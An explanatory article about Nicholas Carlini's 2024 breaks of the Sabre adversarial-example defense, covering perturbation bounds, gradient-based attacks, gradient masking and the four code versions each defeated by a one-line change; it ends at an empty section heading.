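# Carlini's 2024 attack on the Sabre adversarial-example defense

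## Adversarial examples and what the Sabre paper claimed

Sabre is a method for protecting machine-learning classifiers against inputs that an attacker has altered. Alec F. Diallo and Paul Patras described it in *Sabre* (2024), a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. They reported that it was about three times as robust as the best earlier defenses. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, Nicholas Carlini, who specializes in attacking such defenses, posted *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, a short paper that traced the result to a bug in the evaluation code. When Carlini changed one line of that code, the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras responded with revised code, which included a component their paper had not described, and Carlini broke this version by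 changing one more line. In late May, Diallo and Patras supplied further code, and Carlini broke the defense a third time by disabling one line. The last version of Carlini's paper is dated 1 July 2024.

### Small changes and the perturbation bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For images, the change is usually measured by the max norm, under which the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount ε (epsilon), the perturbation bound. With pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white, an altered image x′ is allowed if |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel of the original image x.

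On MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, researchers usually set ε at 0.3. An attacker can then make a black pixel as bright as 0.3 and a white pixel as dark as 0.7. Carlini's (2024) blog post about the Sabre case, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, shows three altered copies of a 7 at this bound: one with every pixel brighter, one with every pixel darker, and one with a speckle of both. All three still look like a 7 to a person. Carlini picked the random-looking speckle because it makes a simple classifier label the 7 as a 0.

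CIFAR-10 consists of small color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual bound there is much tighter, at 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, a difference that people hardly notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why such small changes can matter. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each change raises the total, which increases by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so n = 3,072. At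 ε = 8/255, the total rises by about 96 times the average weight size, although each value moves by only about 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and it can be measured by running the test set. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the bound allows. Measuring it exactly would require determining whether any altered version of each image within the bound fools the model, which usually takes too much computation, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Researchers instead run the best attack they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.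 This gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist within the bound.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how large the error can be. The paper used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. Its CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. An evaluation that stopped at the one-step attack would have overstated robustness by at least ten percentage points.

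Defenders have a heavier burden than attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the asymmetry: one working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while a defender has to show that no attack works. Diallo and Patras claimed that Sabre meets a demanding standard, robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model and the defense completely. This is the usual standard, and Carlini and colleagues justify it by arguing that a defender cannot reasonably expect the workings of a defense to stay secret. They also ask defenders to try adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense being tested. An off-the-shelf attack may fail against a new defense merely because nobody has adjusted it.

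### Attacks that follow the gradient

The standard white-box attack under a max-norm bound is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for every pixel how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Starting from the original image, or from a random point within the bound, the attacker repeats one update:

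x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) )

- x(t) is the image after t steps.
- The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel: +1 where brightening raises the loss, −1 where darkening does, and 0 where the gradient is zero.
- α (alpha) is the step size, the distance each pixel moves in one step.
- Proj is the projection. It takes any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the nearest allowed value.

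Despite the word "descent", the attack climbs: each step tries to make the loss larger.

The step size α and the number of steps together limit how far the attack can move each pixel. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a pixel by 0.4, against a bound of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2/255, enough for 14/255, against a bound of 8/255. Ten steps of 0.01 from the original MNIST image could change each pixel by at most 0.1, so the attack would only test a bound of 0.1, even if the reported ε were larger. If α is very large, pixels jump between the edges of the allowed range and the attack misses the values in between.

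The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the one-step case. The attacker starts at the original image, sets α equal to ε and moves once:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇L(x, y) )

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM's single step gives the most damaging change the bound allows. For a deep network it is a rough guess, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can correct its course.

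Both attacks use the model's gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Rounding can easily cause this. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, since both values become 0.5. The gradient is zero, so PGD doesn't change the image. But an attacker with a bound of 0.3 can easily move the same pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The rounding has hidden the direction of the attack but removed few, if any, of the adversarial examples.

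Athalye and colleagues found that this was common. They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and seven relied on gradients that were of no use to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of their categories, "shattered gradients", covers gradients that do not exist or are wrong, and they noted that defenders can produce these by accident, for instance through numerical instability. A masked gradient is therefore not evidence of bad faith, and a defense's builders can easily mistake it for robustness.

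### Attacking through a preprocessor

Many defenses, Sabre included, put a cleaning stage in front of a classifier. Call the preprocessor p and the classifier f. The defended system first computes a cleaned image z = p(x) and then classifies it, so its output is f(p(x)). To run PGD on the whole system, the attacker needs to know how the loss depends on the original pixels x, and the chain rule of calculus splits that dependence into two factors:

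∂L/∂x = (∂p/∂x)ᵀ · (∂L/∂z), with z = p(x)

The factor ∂L/∂z measures how the loss changes with the cleaned image. The factor ∂p/∂x is a table of derivatives measuring how each cleaned pixel changes with each original pixel, and the ᵀ (transpose) swaps its rows and columns so that each derivative multiplies the right entry of ∂L/∂z. If p rounds its input, every entry in the table is zero for almost all inputs, so the product is zero even when the classifier's own gradient is informative.

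Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this situation. The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass, so the classifier receives the same image it would in use. When computing the gradient, the attacker replaces ∂p/∂x with the derivative of a smoother function that behaves much like p. For a cleaning stage, the natural substitute is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because a preprocessor that removes faint noise changes the image only slightly, so p(x) ≈ x. The derivative of the identity is 1 for each pixel with respect to itself and 0 otherwise, so the attacker can drop ∂p/∂x and use ∂L/∂z alone. The resulting direction is only approximate, but Athalye and colleagues found that it was still good enough to produce adversarial examples over many steps, though the attack often needed more steps than usual.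 They also found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

BPDA helps when p has no useful gradient. When p is smooth and its gradient is informative, the ordinary calculation is often sufficient, and the substitute can weaken the attack by discarding that information. Suppose p averages each pixel with its neighbors. The classifier's own gradient might point toward a fine checkerboard pattern, which the averaging would remove before the image reached the classifier. The true gradient accounts for the averaging, so it points toward broader patterns that survive it. If the identity replaces the averaging in the gradient calculation, PGD could use all its steps adding a checkerboard that the averaging then removes. Athalye and colleagues remark that BPDA can sometimes yield a more useful gradient even on a differentiable system, but an evaluator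 who uses it there has to check that the substitute makes the attack stronger.

### Sabre's design and headline claims

*Sabre: Cutting through Adversarial Noise with Adaptive Spectral Filtering and Input Reconstruction*, by Diallo and Patras, describes a preprocessor with two stages. The first, spectral filtering, treats an image as a sum of patterns, from broad shapes to fine detail, and weakens some of them. A neural network then reconstructs a clean input from the filtered image and passes it to the classifier f. Sabre also uses adversarial training on f, which gives some robustness even without a preprocessor.

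"Adaptive" refers to the strength of the filter. In their reply to Carlini, Diallo and Patras described Sabre as noise reduction that filters more strongly when the input contains more noise. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* includes code excerpts in which the object that wraps the defense takes four settings, `eps`, `wave`, `use_rand` and `n_variants`. The reconstruction stage is called `DenoisingCNN` and appears to be a convolutional network, the standard type for images. `eps` is the perturbation bound. The names of the other settings suggest that the filter uses wavelets, which are short wave patterns at different scales, and that the defense can add randomness and process several variants of an input, although names in code are weak evidence of what a method does.

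Carlini quotes the paper as claiming that Sabre was about three times as robust as the state of the art, that it cut the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%, and that it was "end-to-end" differentiable. If the success rates cover the whole test set, they correspond to robust accuracies of 71% and 89%. Seven years earlier, Mądry and colleagues' network had reached 45.8% at the same bound and 87.3% on unattacked images. An accuracy of 89% under a strong attack would have meant nearly eliminating the loss of accuracy from attacks, a problem that most proposed defenses had failed to solve.

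The claim about differentiability directly affects how to test the other two. A system is end-to-end differentiable if every operation between the input pixels and the class scores has a derivative, so that the chain rule applies through both f and p. For such a defense, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* attacking the entire system, including the preprocessor, with plain gradient methods where possible. They had followed that approach to break thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had already undergone some form of adaptive testing. For Sabre, this means running PGD with the real derivative of p, not a substitute, and reporting the remaining accuracy.

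## Signs of a faulty evaluation in the published results

Some of the robustness figures in the Sabre paper exceed limits that hold for every classifier, so a reader could have found strong evidence against them without running any code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* lists these figures, along with several weaker reasons for suspicion, and includes the replies of Diallo and Patras.

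### Accuracy at a bound of 0.5

Diallo and Patras plotted Sabre's accuracy against the perturbation bound, and the plot included ε = 0.5. At that bound no classifier can do better than guessing. The proof is short:

1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of middle gray, which has the value 0.5.
2. An attacker with ε = 0.5 may therefore turn every test image into the same solid gray image.
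3. A classifier that receives the same image every time gives the same answer every time. It is right only for the test images whose true label happens to be that answer.
4. Its accuracy under this attack therefore equals the share of one class in the test set, which is at most the share of the largest class.

Robust accuracy is accuracy under the strongest allowed attack, so it can't be higher than accuracy under an attack that turns every image into the same gray image. The limit is 10% on CIFAR-10, whose test set has ten equally large classes. It is 11.35% on MNIST, where the most common digit, 1, makes up 1,135 of the 10,000 test images. A preprocessor can't raise the limit, because it receives the same gray image each time. Randomness can't raise it either, because a defense that varies its answers still has no information about the true label, and its expected accuracy is an average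 of the class shares.

Carlini's two accounts give different values for Sabre's accuracy at this bound. The blog post puts it at over 60% on MNIST. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* quotes 92.66%, a value that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, extracted from a figure in the Sabre paper. Both values are several times the limit.

Carlini also used GPT-4 to look for flaws in the Sabre paper, and Diallo and Patras objected to this. Their objection is partly fair for the 92.66% figure, since a language model can misread a chart and the decimals may not be exact. But it doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check by hand and which only needs a reading clearly above 11%.

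Diallo and Patras accepted that the limit is sound but replied that an attack may not find the inputs that reach it. They are right, but they concede the main point. At ε = 0.5, adversarial examples exist for nearly nine in ten images, and a one-line program that always returns solid gray will produce them. If the attack in the evaluation missed most of these, the plot reflected a weak attack rather than a strong classifier.

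The attack missed adversarial examples that are known to exist at a bound of 0.5, so it may also have missed some at 0.3, where there is no such simple proof of failure. Readers can't tell from the plot whether it worked properly at 0.3 and failed only at the largest bounds, perhaps because its steps were too few or too short to use the full perturbation allowed.

Carlini and colleagues had already published the solid-gray argument in 2019, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The paper also advises researchers to extend the plot of accuracy against ε until the attack succeeds on every image, because an attack that never does is probably not working. It gives a looser check for CIFAR-10. Noise with a bound of 0.2 already makes most of the dataset's photographs unrecognizable, so high accuracy at that level should make a reader suspicious.

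### Higher accuracy under attack

The second impossible result concerns Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single spoken words. According to the figures that *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reproduces, Sabre classified 83.57% of the recordings correctly without an attack. Its accuracy rose to 91.21% under FGSM, the one-step attack, and to 95.40% and 95.68% in two tests under PGD, which takes many steps.

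An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, since a change of zero is within any bound. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs, which was 83.57% here. The second PGD test exceeded this limit by a wide margin, with the attack reducing Sabre's error rate by almost three-quarters, from 16.43% on the unaltered recordings to 4.32%.

Diallo and Patras attributed this to denoising, saying that the attack triggered Sabre's stronger filtering, which cleaned the recording and made it easier to classify. Carlini replied in the blog post that, if so, returning the input unchanged, attack(x) = x, would be a stronger attack than those in the Sabre paper. Since doing nothing is a weak attack, the paper's attacks must have been even weaker.

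The denoising account may well be correct about what happened inside Sabre, but it explains only why this attack failed. A better attack might still succeed, so the 95.68% figure doesn't measure robustness. The account also implies, oddly, that the designers could have reported a much better clean accuracy by applying stronger filtering to every recording, since this would have raised accuracy from about 84% to about 95%.

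In the same figures, PGD also did less damage than FGSM, an anomaly that the denoising reply does not explain. Since FGSM is the one-step case of PGD, a properly tuned PGD attack should do at least as well. When it does worse, the likely causes are a mistake in the attack or gradient masking. An attack that follows a misleading gradient for many steps can easily do worse than one that follows it for a single step.

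### The 2019 checklist

Comparing PGD with FGSM is one item on a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Carlini and colleagues compiled the list from defenses that others had broken, and they included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several of them. They warned against applying the list mechanically, because some worthless defenses could pass every item, and adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practiced it, one of the strongest defenses then known, does not pass them all.

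Some of Carlini's criticisms of Sabre are more serious than others. Accuracy that rises under attack contradicts the definition of robust accuracy, so the evaluation must be wrong. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* also lists several missing experiments, which only leave questions open.

The two sides disagreed about one alleged gap, the lack of a gradient-free attack. Such an attack uses only the model's outputs. It might change a few pixels at random, keep the change if the score of the correct class falls, and try again. This is normally less efficient than following the gradient, so Carlini and colleagues recommend it mainly as a test for gradient masking. If the gradient-free attack does better than the gradient-based one, something is wrong with the gradients.

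Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an example. They tested a defense that used activation functions designed to disrupt gradients. The best of their three gradient-based attacks left the defense with 32.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their one gradient-free attack, Square Attack, reduced it to 20.44%. An evaluator who includes a gradient-free attack therefore also has to compare its results with those of the gradient-based attacks, preferably image by image, and investigate the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

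Carlini also noted that the paper lacked a random-noise test. The checklist suggests trying at least 10,000 random changes on each input and confirming that they succeed less often than the white-box attacks. This test would have been especially informative for Sabre because, if the denoising account is right, random noise should also trigger the stronger filtering and raise accuracy. If noise had raised accuracy about as much as PGD did, the result would have supported that account and shown that PGD was no better an attack than random noise.

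The last item on the checklist is about ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. The two sides disagreed over whether the Sabre paper had met this requirement. Designers often use ablations to show that every component contributes to the reported accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues want them as a test of the attack. They ask the evaluator to remove the components that are supposed to provide security and check that the attack now succeeds. If the stripped-down model still looks robust, the attack is probably broken. An ablation in which accuracy falls a little with each missing component would show that every component contributes, but not that the attack works.

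In the printed exchange, Carlini answered only two of the replies, on adaptive attacks and on threat models (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and may do). The blog post addresses the denoising reply. Carlini left the others unanswered, including those on ε = 0.5 and ablations. The lack of an answer on ε = 0.5 matters little, because the limit is already conceded in the reply. The dispute over ablations is harder to settle, but the case against the published figures does not depend on it.

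### What counts as an adaptive attack

Diallo and Patras maintained that they had evaluated Sabre with adaptive attacks, by which they meant running several fixed attacks and choosing the one that worked best. Researchers on adversarial examples use that term only for attacks designed against the particular defense, and Carlini and colleagues call testing with such attacks the most important part of any defense paper.

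Taking the best of several attacks is sensible, particularly when the evaluator does it separately for each image. Suppose two attacks fool the model on opposite halves of the test images. Reporting only the better attack gives an accuracy of 50%, but taking the better attack for each image gives 0%. Still, neither attack was designed for the defense, and both may fail for the same reason.

The best-known fixed collection is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in their 2020 paper. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user:

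- Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function.
- A third uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.
- The fourth is Square Attack, which searches at random.

AutoAttack is a collection of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is therefore a much better test than the ones many researchers had devised for their own defenses.

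Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and their results show why a fixed attack can fail. The usual loss function has a gradient close to zero when a classifier's confidence in its answer is close to 100%, and computer arithmetic may round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large number raises its confidence without changing its decisions or making it more robust, but PGD with the usual loss then stops working. One CIFAR-10 model seemed to be 79.67% accurate under AutoAttack's first version of PGD, which uses this loss. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% under the second version, whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

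AutoAttack handles this case because its designers anticipated it, but they could not anticipate every case. When a defense has a preprocessor, three of AutoAttack's four attacks depend on the gradient the code returns for the whole system, and an error in that gradient would misdirect all three. The fourth, Square Attack, would not be affected, but it often does badly against defenses that use randomness, and Sabre's code had a setting for randomness. One randomized model kept 79.32% accuracy under Square Attack but only 11.69% under a gradient-based attack.

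Tramèr and colleagues put the general point as an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Four of the thirteen defenses they broke had also been tested with AutoAttack, and on two of those four it succeeded only partly, while their tailored attacks succeeded completely. Someone designing a tailored attack can inspect the gradients, find the component that makes them useless and work around it. Picking the best result from a fixed list of attacks involves none of these steps, so the evaluation Diallo and Patras described was not adaptive in the usual sense.

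### The defenses used for comparison

The claim that Sabre was about three times as robust as earlier defenses depends on the figures for those defenses as well as Sabre's own. One of those defenses, ME-Net (Yang et al., 2019), broadly resembles Sabre. Its preprocessor randomly discards many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, and a classifier trained on such reconstructions labels the result.

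ME-Net was a poor defense to compare against by 2024, because two teams had broken it in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the original style of attack, which left accuracies of 35% for the standard version and 50% for a version with adversarial training. They then accounted for the defense's randomness by averaging the gradient over 40 random choices of pixels at every step, and the accuracies fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%, so adding ME-Net had made the network less robust.

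Diallo and Patras attributed the break of ME-Net to AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's work also supports this, as their attacks reduced ME-Net's accuracy from the reported 52.8% to 26.3% with adversarial training, and from 40.8% to 18.2% without it. But Croce and Hein had adjusted their attacks for randomized defenses, averaging 20 gradients at each step of PGD. Whichever team deserves the credit, a later paper gains little by outperforming ME-Net. Carlini and colleagues had asked researchers to compare new defenses with the accuracy of old ones under the strongest known attacks, because any higher figure in the original paper is wrong.

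The figure for adversarial training was a more serious problem, because that method had survived years of attacks. The Sabre paper reported that it had about 30% accuracy on MNIST, where about 90% is normal. Croce and Hein measured 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' network at ε = 0.3, using all four parts of AutoAttack. A reader who knew just that result would have seen that something was wrong with the Sabre paper's comparison.

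Diallo and Patras said they had trained their version on 7-step attacks, while the better-known results came from training with 40 steps. This may be part of the cause. If they kept the step length of 0.01 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, seven steps could move a pixel by at most 0.07 from where the attack started. The attack would then have searched only a small part of the range that a bound of 0.3 allows, and the network would have trained on weaker adversarial examples. But in that case they had compared Sabre with a badly configured competitor, and the gap between the two is weak evidence about Sabre. Training with few steps also doesn't have to lead to a result as low as 30%. Wong and colleagues trained an MNIST network on one-step attacks, and Croce and Hein still measured its accuracy at 82.93%.

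## Four versions of the code and four short attacks

The impossible figures in the Sabre paper came from the code that ran the attacks. By June 2024, Diallo and Patras had supplied four versions of that code, and each time Carlini broke the defense with a small change. All four attacks are variations on PGD, and none needed a new idea. They differ because each version had a different problem with the gradient.

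### Version 1: an unnecessary wrapper

The first public release ran Sabre's preprocessor inside a wrapper called `BPDAWrapper`, which replaced the preprocessor with the identity function when calculating gradients. BPDA is meant for preprocessors with no usable gradient, but Sabre's preprocessor had one, and the wrapper discarded it.

A hypothetical two-pixel image shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the preprocessor replaces both pixels with their average, and the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the cleaned pixels is (3, −1). The loss would rise if the first cleaned pixel became brighter and the second darker.

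- **With the identity as substitute**, PGD takes the signs of (3, −1) and moves the original pixels by (+ε, −ε). Their average stays the same, so the classifier receives exactly the same input as before and the loss doesn't change. Further steps don't help, because the attacker computes the same gradient each time.
- **With the true gradient**, each original pixel contributes half of its value to both cleaned pixels, so its entry is ½ · 3 + ½ · (−1) = 1. The gradient is (1, 1), and PGD moves the pixels by (+ε, +ε). Both cleaned pixels rise by ε, and the loss rises by about 3ε − ε = 2ε.

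Sabre's filter is more complicated than an average, but it also removes some patterns and lets others through, so the same thing can happen there.

Carlini deleted the wrapper from the line that called the preprocessor and left the rest of the attack alone. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% with the same 7 steps and to 0% with 100 steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 0%. Adversarial training alone normally leaves a network with much higher accuracy on both datasets, so either the training in Sabre was weak or the preprocessor made the classifier easier to attack.

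Repeating the attack once with the ordinary gradient would have exposed the problem.

### Version 2: rounding that reversed the attack

According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras replied that their first release had been incomplete, and they released a new version. This version included a step that the paper had not described, which was rounding pixel values, a form of discretization. The code set the number of decimal places from the perturbation bound ε by computing −⌊log₁₀(1.25 ε)⌋ − 1, where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and limiting the result to 0 or 1. It therefore rounded to whole numbers when ε was at least 0.08 and to tenths when ε was smaller. At the usual bounds, this made every MNIST pixel roughly 0 or 1 (binarization) and put every CIFAR-10 color value near one of eleven levels.

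The function in version 2 was called `diff_round`, presumably for "differentiable rounding". Unlike ordinary rounding, it did have a slope, but a negative one. Between two jumps from one level to the next, its output has the form

r(x) = q − c · x

- x is the original pixel value.
- q is a constant that depends only on the level to which x belongs, so its derivative is zero.
- c is a small positive number that the code calls an error coefficient.

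The slope is therefore −c almost everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the attacker is

∂L/∂x = −c · ∂L/∂r

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny c reverses the attack as completely as a large one. Every step then moves the pixels opposite to the direction that would raise the classifier's loss.

This gradient is correct for very small changes. With c = 0.01, brightening a pixel from 0.60 to 0.70, both of which round to 1, lowers the output from 0.994 to 0.993, so the function does slope downward there. But brightening a pixel from 0.4 to 0.6 crosses the rounding cutoff and raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1. The attacker needs those jumps, and the derivative doesn't reflect them.

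A smooth version of rounding that slopes in the right direction is easy to write down. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel with a weighted average of all the levels, but only when calculating the gradient. Nearby levels got much more weight. For levels 0 and 1, this produces an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply around 0.5, so its gradient points toward the jump from 0 to 1.

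Carlini changed one line to put `diff_round` inside a BPDA wrapper, using the identity function as a simpler substitute. The bug in version 2 was that this wrapper was missing, after version 1 had included one that should not have been there.

The repaired attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, but Carlini had trained the CIFAR-10 model for this test, and Diallo and Patras might have trained a better one. On MNIST the attack succeeded on only 21% of images, which left the model about 79% accurate.

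### How much of the MNIST result was binarization

The 79% on MNIST reflects some real protection, because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a bound of 0.3, an attacker can't push a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the cutoff, so binarization undoes any change to it. Only the gray pixels in between, mostly along the edges of the pen strokes, remain open to attack. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) had already explained this in a study of simple input filters.

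Carlini compared the 21% with a figure from that study, in which attacks succeeded on 13% of images when the network had only a binary filter. By this comparison, Sabre had made binarization worse. But the 13% comes from a test on 100 images in which the attacker did not know about the filter, while Carlini's attack took the rounding into account. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are a fairer comparison, because they used 100 steps of BPDA through the rounding at the same bound of 0.3.

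| Defense on MNIST | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Binarization, ordinary network (*Feature Squeezing*) | Repeated gradient steps, filter unknown to attacker | 87% |
| Binarization, ordinary network (Chen and colleagues) | BPDA | 75.39% |
| Binarization, ordinary network retrained on binarized images (Chen and colleagues) | BPDA | 80.91% |
| Adversarial training without binarization (Chen and colleagues) | PGD | 92.72% |
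| Binarization, adversarially trained network (Chen and colleagues) | BPDA | 97.32% |
| Sabre, version 2 (Carlini) | PGD with BPDA for the rounding | about 79% |

Sabre did about as well as binarizing the inputs to an ordinary network, so Carlini's comparison is somewhat too harsh on that point. But Sabre also included adversarial training, and the adversarially trained networks in the table did much better, with or without binarization. The networks and attack settings differ, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but this gap is at least 13 points. The results show no sign that the spectral filter or the reconstruction network added anything.

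Binarization works less well on photographs than on MNIST because the color values in photographs are spread over the whole range, and many lie close to a cutoff. Chen and colleagues found that rounding to a handful of levels barely helped on CIFAR-10. Under attack at ε = 8/255, an adversarially trained network had 45.50% accuracy without rounding and 46.80% with eight levels. Rounding to two levels would prevent the attacker from changing most of the rounded values, but it also destroys information that the classifier needs. Accuracy fell from 87.25% to 74.59% on unaltered images, and to 34.30% under attack.

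### Six weeks without new code

Carlini sent the second attack to Diallo and Patras about six weeks before publishing, so in late March 2024. They replied that version 2 was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. By Carlini's account, six emails over the next six weeks did not produce the adjusted code, a description of the change, or a pointer to where the paper described it. Carlini then asked the symposium's program chairs for help, but several exchanges with them brought nothing new.

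On 6 May, Carlini published the two breaks. Readers therefore first learned of the case while a third version was promised but not available.

### Version 3: rounding with no gradient

Diallo and Patras supplied new code on 24 May and again on 27 May. Carlini describes a patch of about 300 lines, again with changes that the paper did not document. The new code rounded values to eight levels, this time with an operation whose gradient was zero, so PGD never moved the image from its starting point. Accuracy under this attack appeared to be 90%, but because the attack did nothing, that figure is Sabre's accuracy without a working attack.

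Carlini again changed one line, commenting out the rounding during the attack to give PGD a usable gradient. Carlini then restored the rounding to test the resulting images, and accuracy was 0%. This test used the model that Diallo and Patras had trained, so the doubt about Carlini's own CIFAR-10 model no longer applied.

The attack worked well even though its images were built against a system without rounding and had to fool a system with it. Athalye and colleagues had found that leaving the real preprocessor out of the forward pass usually weakens an attack badly. A rough calculation may explain why it didn't matter here. Suppose the eight levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so that neighboring levels are 1/7 apart, and suppose the attack brightens a large number of evenly spread color values by 8/255, or 0.031. There are seven cutoffs between the levels, and a value crosses one if it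 starts less than 0.031 below it. About 22% of the values (7 × 0.031) do. The rounded value of each of these jumps by 1/7, or 0.143, and the other rounded values don't change.

The average change after rounding is thus 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, the same as the attacker's original change. Rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer values without shrinking it on average, so a perturbation somewhat stronger than necessary can easily survive it.

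The second version of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, dated 27 May, included this break. Carlini also added it to the blog post and wrote that there was "nothing new to learn from this third break".

### Version 4: an attack that improved accuracy

On 4 June, Diallo and Patras supplied a fourth version without any rounding, the operation that had spoiled the gradient in versions 2 and 3. The unmodified PGD attack raised Sabre's accuracy to 100% instead of lowering it.

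Carlini then put a minus sign in front of the step size α. The attack now moved every pixel against the computed gradient, which should have lowered the loss, but accuracy fell to 4%.

The result looks much like version 2, in which the computed gradient also pointed the wrong way. Small steps along a correct gradient raise the loss by definition, so they couldn't produce this result. Very large steps can overshoot, but they are unlikely to give perfect accuracy in one direction and 4% in the other. A reversed sign somewhere in the preprocessor, the loss or the attack would explain both numbers. Nobody has publicly identified the cause, but it can't be `diff_round`, because the rounding had been removed.

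The break is easy to verify without explaining it. To check an adversarial example, someone measures how far each pixel has moved, runs the defended classifier on the image and looks at the answer. How the attacker found the image makes no difference. Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras would not check the examples, so they have not confirmed the 4% figure.

The fourth break appears in the third version of the paper, dated 1 July, but that version's abstract still describes only the first three.

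### Whether the original defense included rounding

Carlini says Diallo and Patras contradicted themselves about whether rounding had been part of the defense from the start. They presented version 2 as a more complete copy of their code, which implies that the paper's experiments had used rounding. They also said the paper could omit such details because space was short and the details were not fundamental to the method. They then removed rounding in version 4.

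Carlini objects that these positions don't fit together. If the new component is unnecessary, the defense is insecure with or without it, and if it is necessary, the paper should have described it. On MNIST, it was necessary. Under a working attack, accuracy was 0% without rounding in version 1 and about 79% with it in version 2, so nearly all the measurable robustness came with the component that the paper left out. On CIFAR-10, rounding made no difference, since the attack succeeded on every image either way. The argument about space is also weak, because the paper by Diallo and Patras takes up 19 pages of the proceedings and one sentence would have been enough to explain that the method rounds its input.

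The published claims don't hold up whether or not the original experiments included rounding. If they did, the defense that the paper called "end-to-end" differentiable was not differentiable in any way useful to an attacker, and its MNIST result depended largely on a filter that others had studied seven years earlier. If they didn't, the symposium accepted version 1, which has 0% accuracy under attack.

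The emails behind this dispute are private, and only Carlini has described them. Diallo and Patras may remember the exchange differently, or may have meant something narrower by "incomplete" than Carlini thought. It is also quite possible that they lost track of which code had produced which result, which is easy to do when cleaning up a project for release. Anyone with the code can repeat the breaks of versions 1 and 2 without relying on anyone's memory, because Carlini printed the changed lines.

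Diallo and Patras do not appear to have published a correction, another reply or a new version of the code since then. Diallo's personal website, which has news items up to November 2025, still lists the Sabre paper among recent publications and does not mention the attacks.

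## What the case shows about testing and reviewing defenses

### What reviewers could have caught

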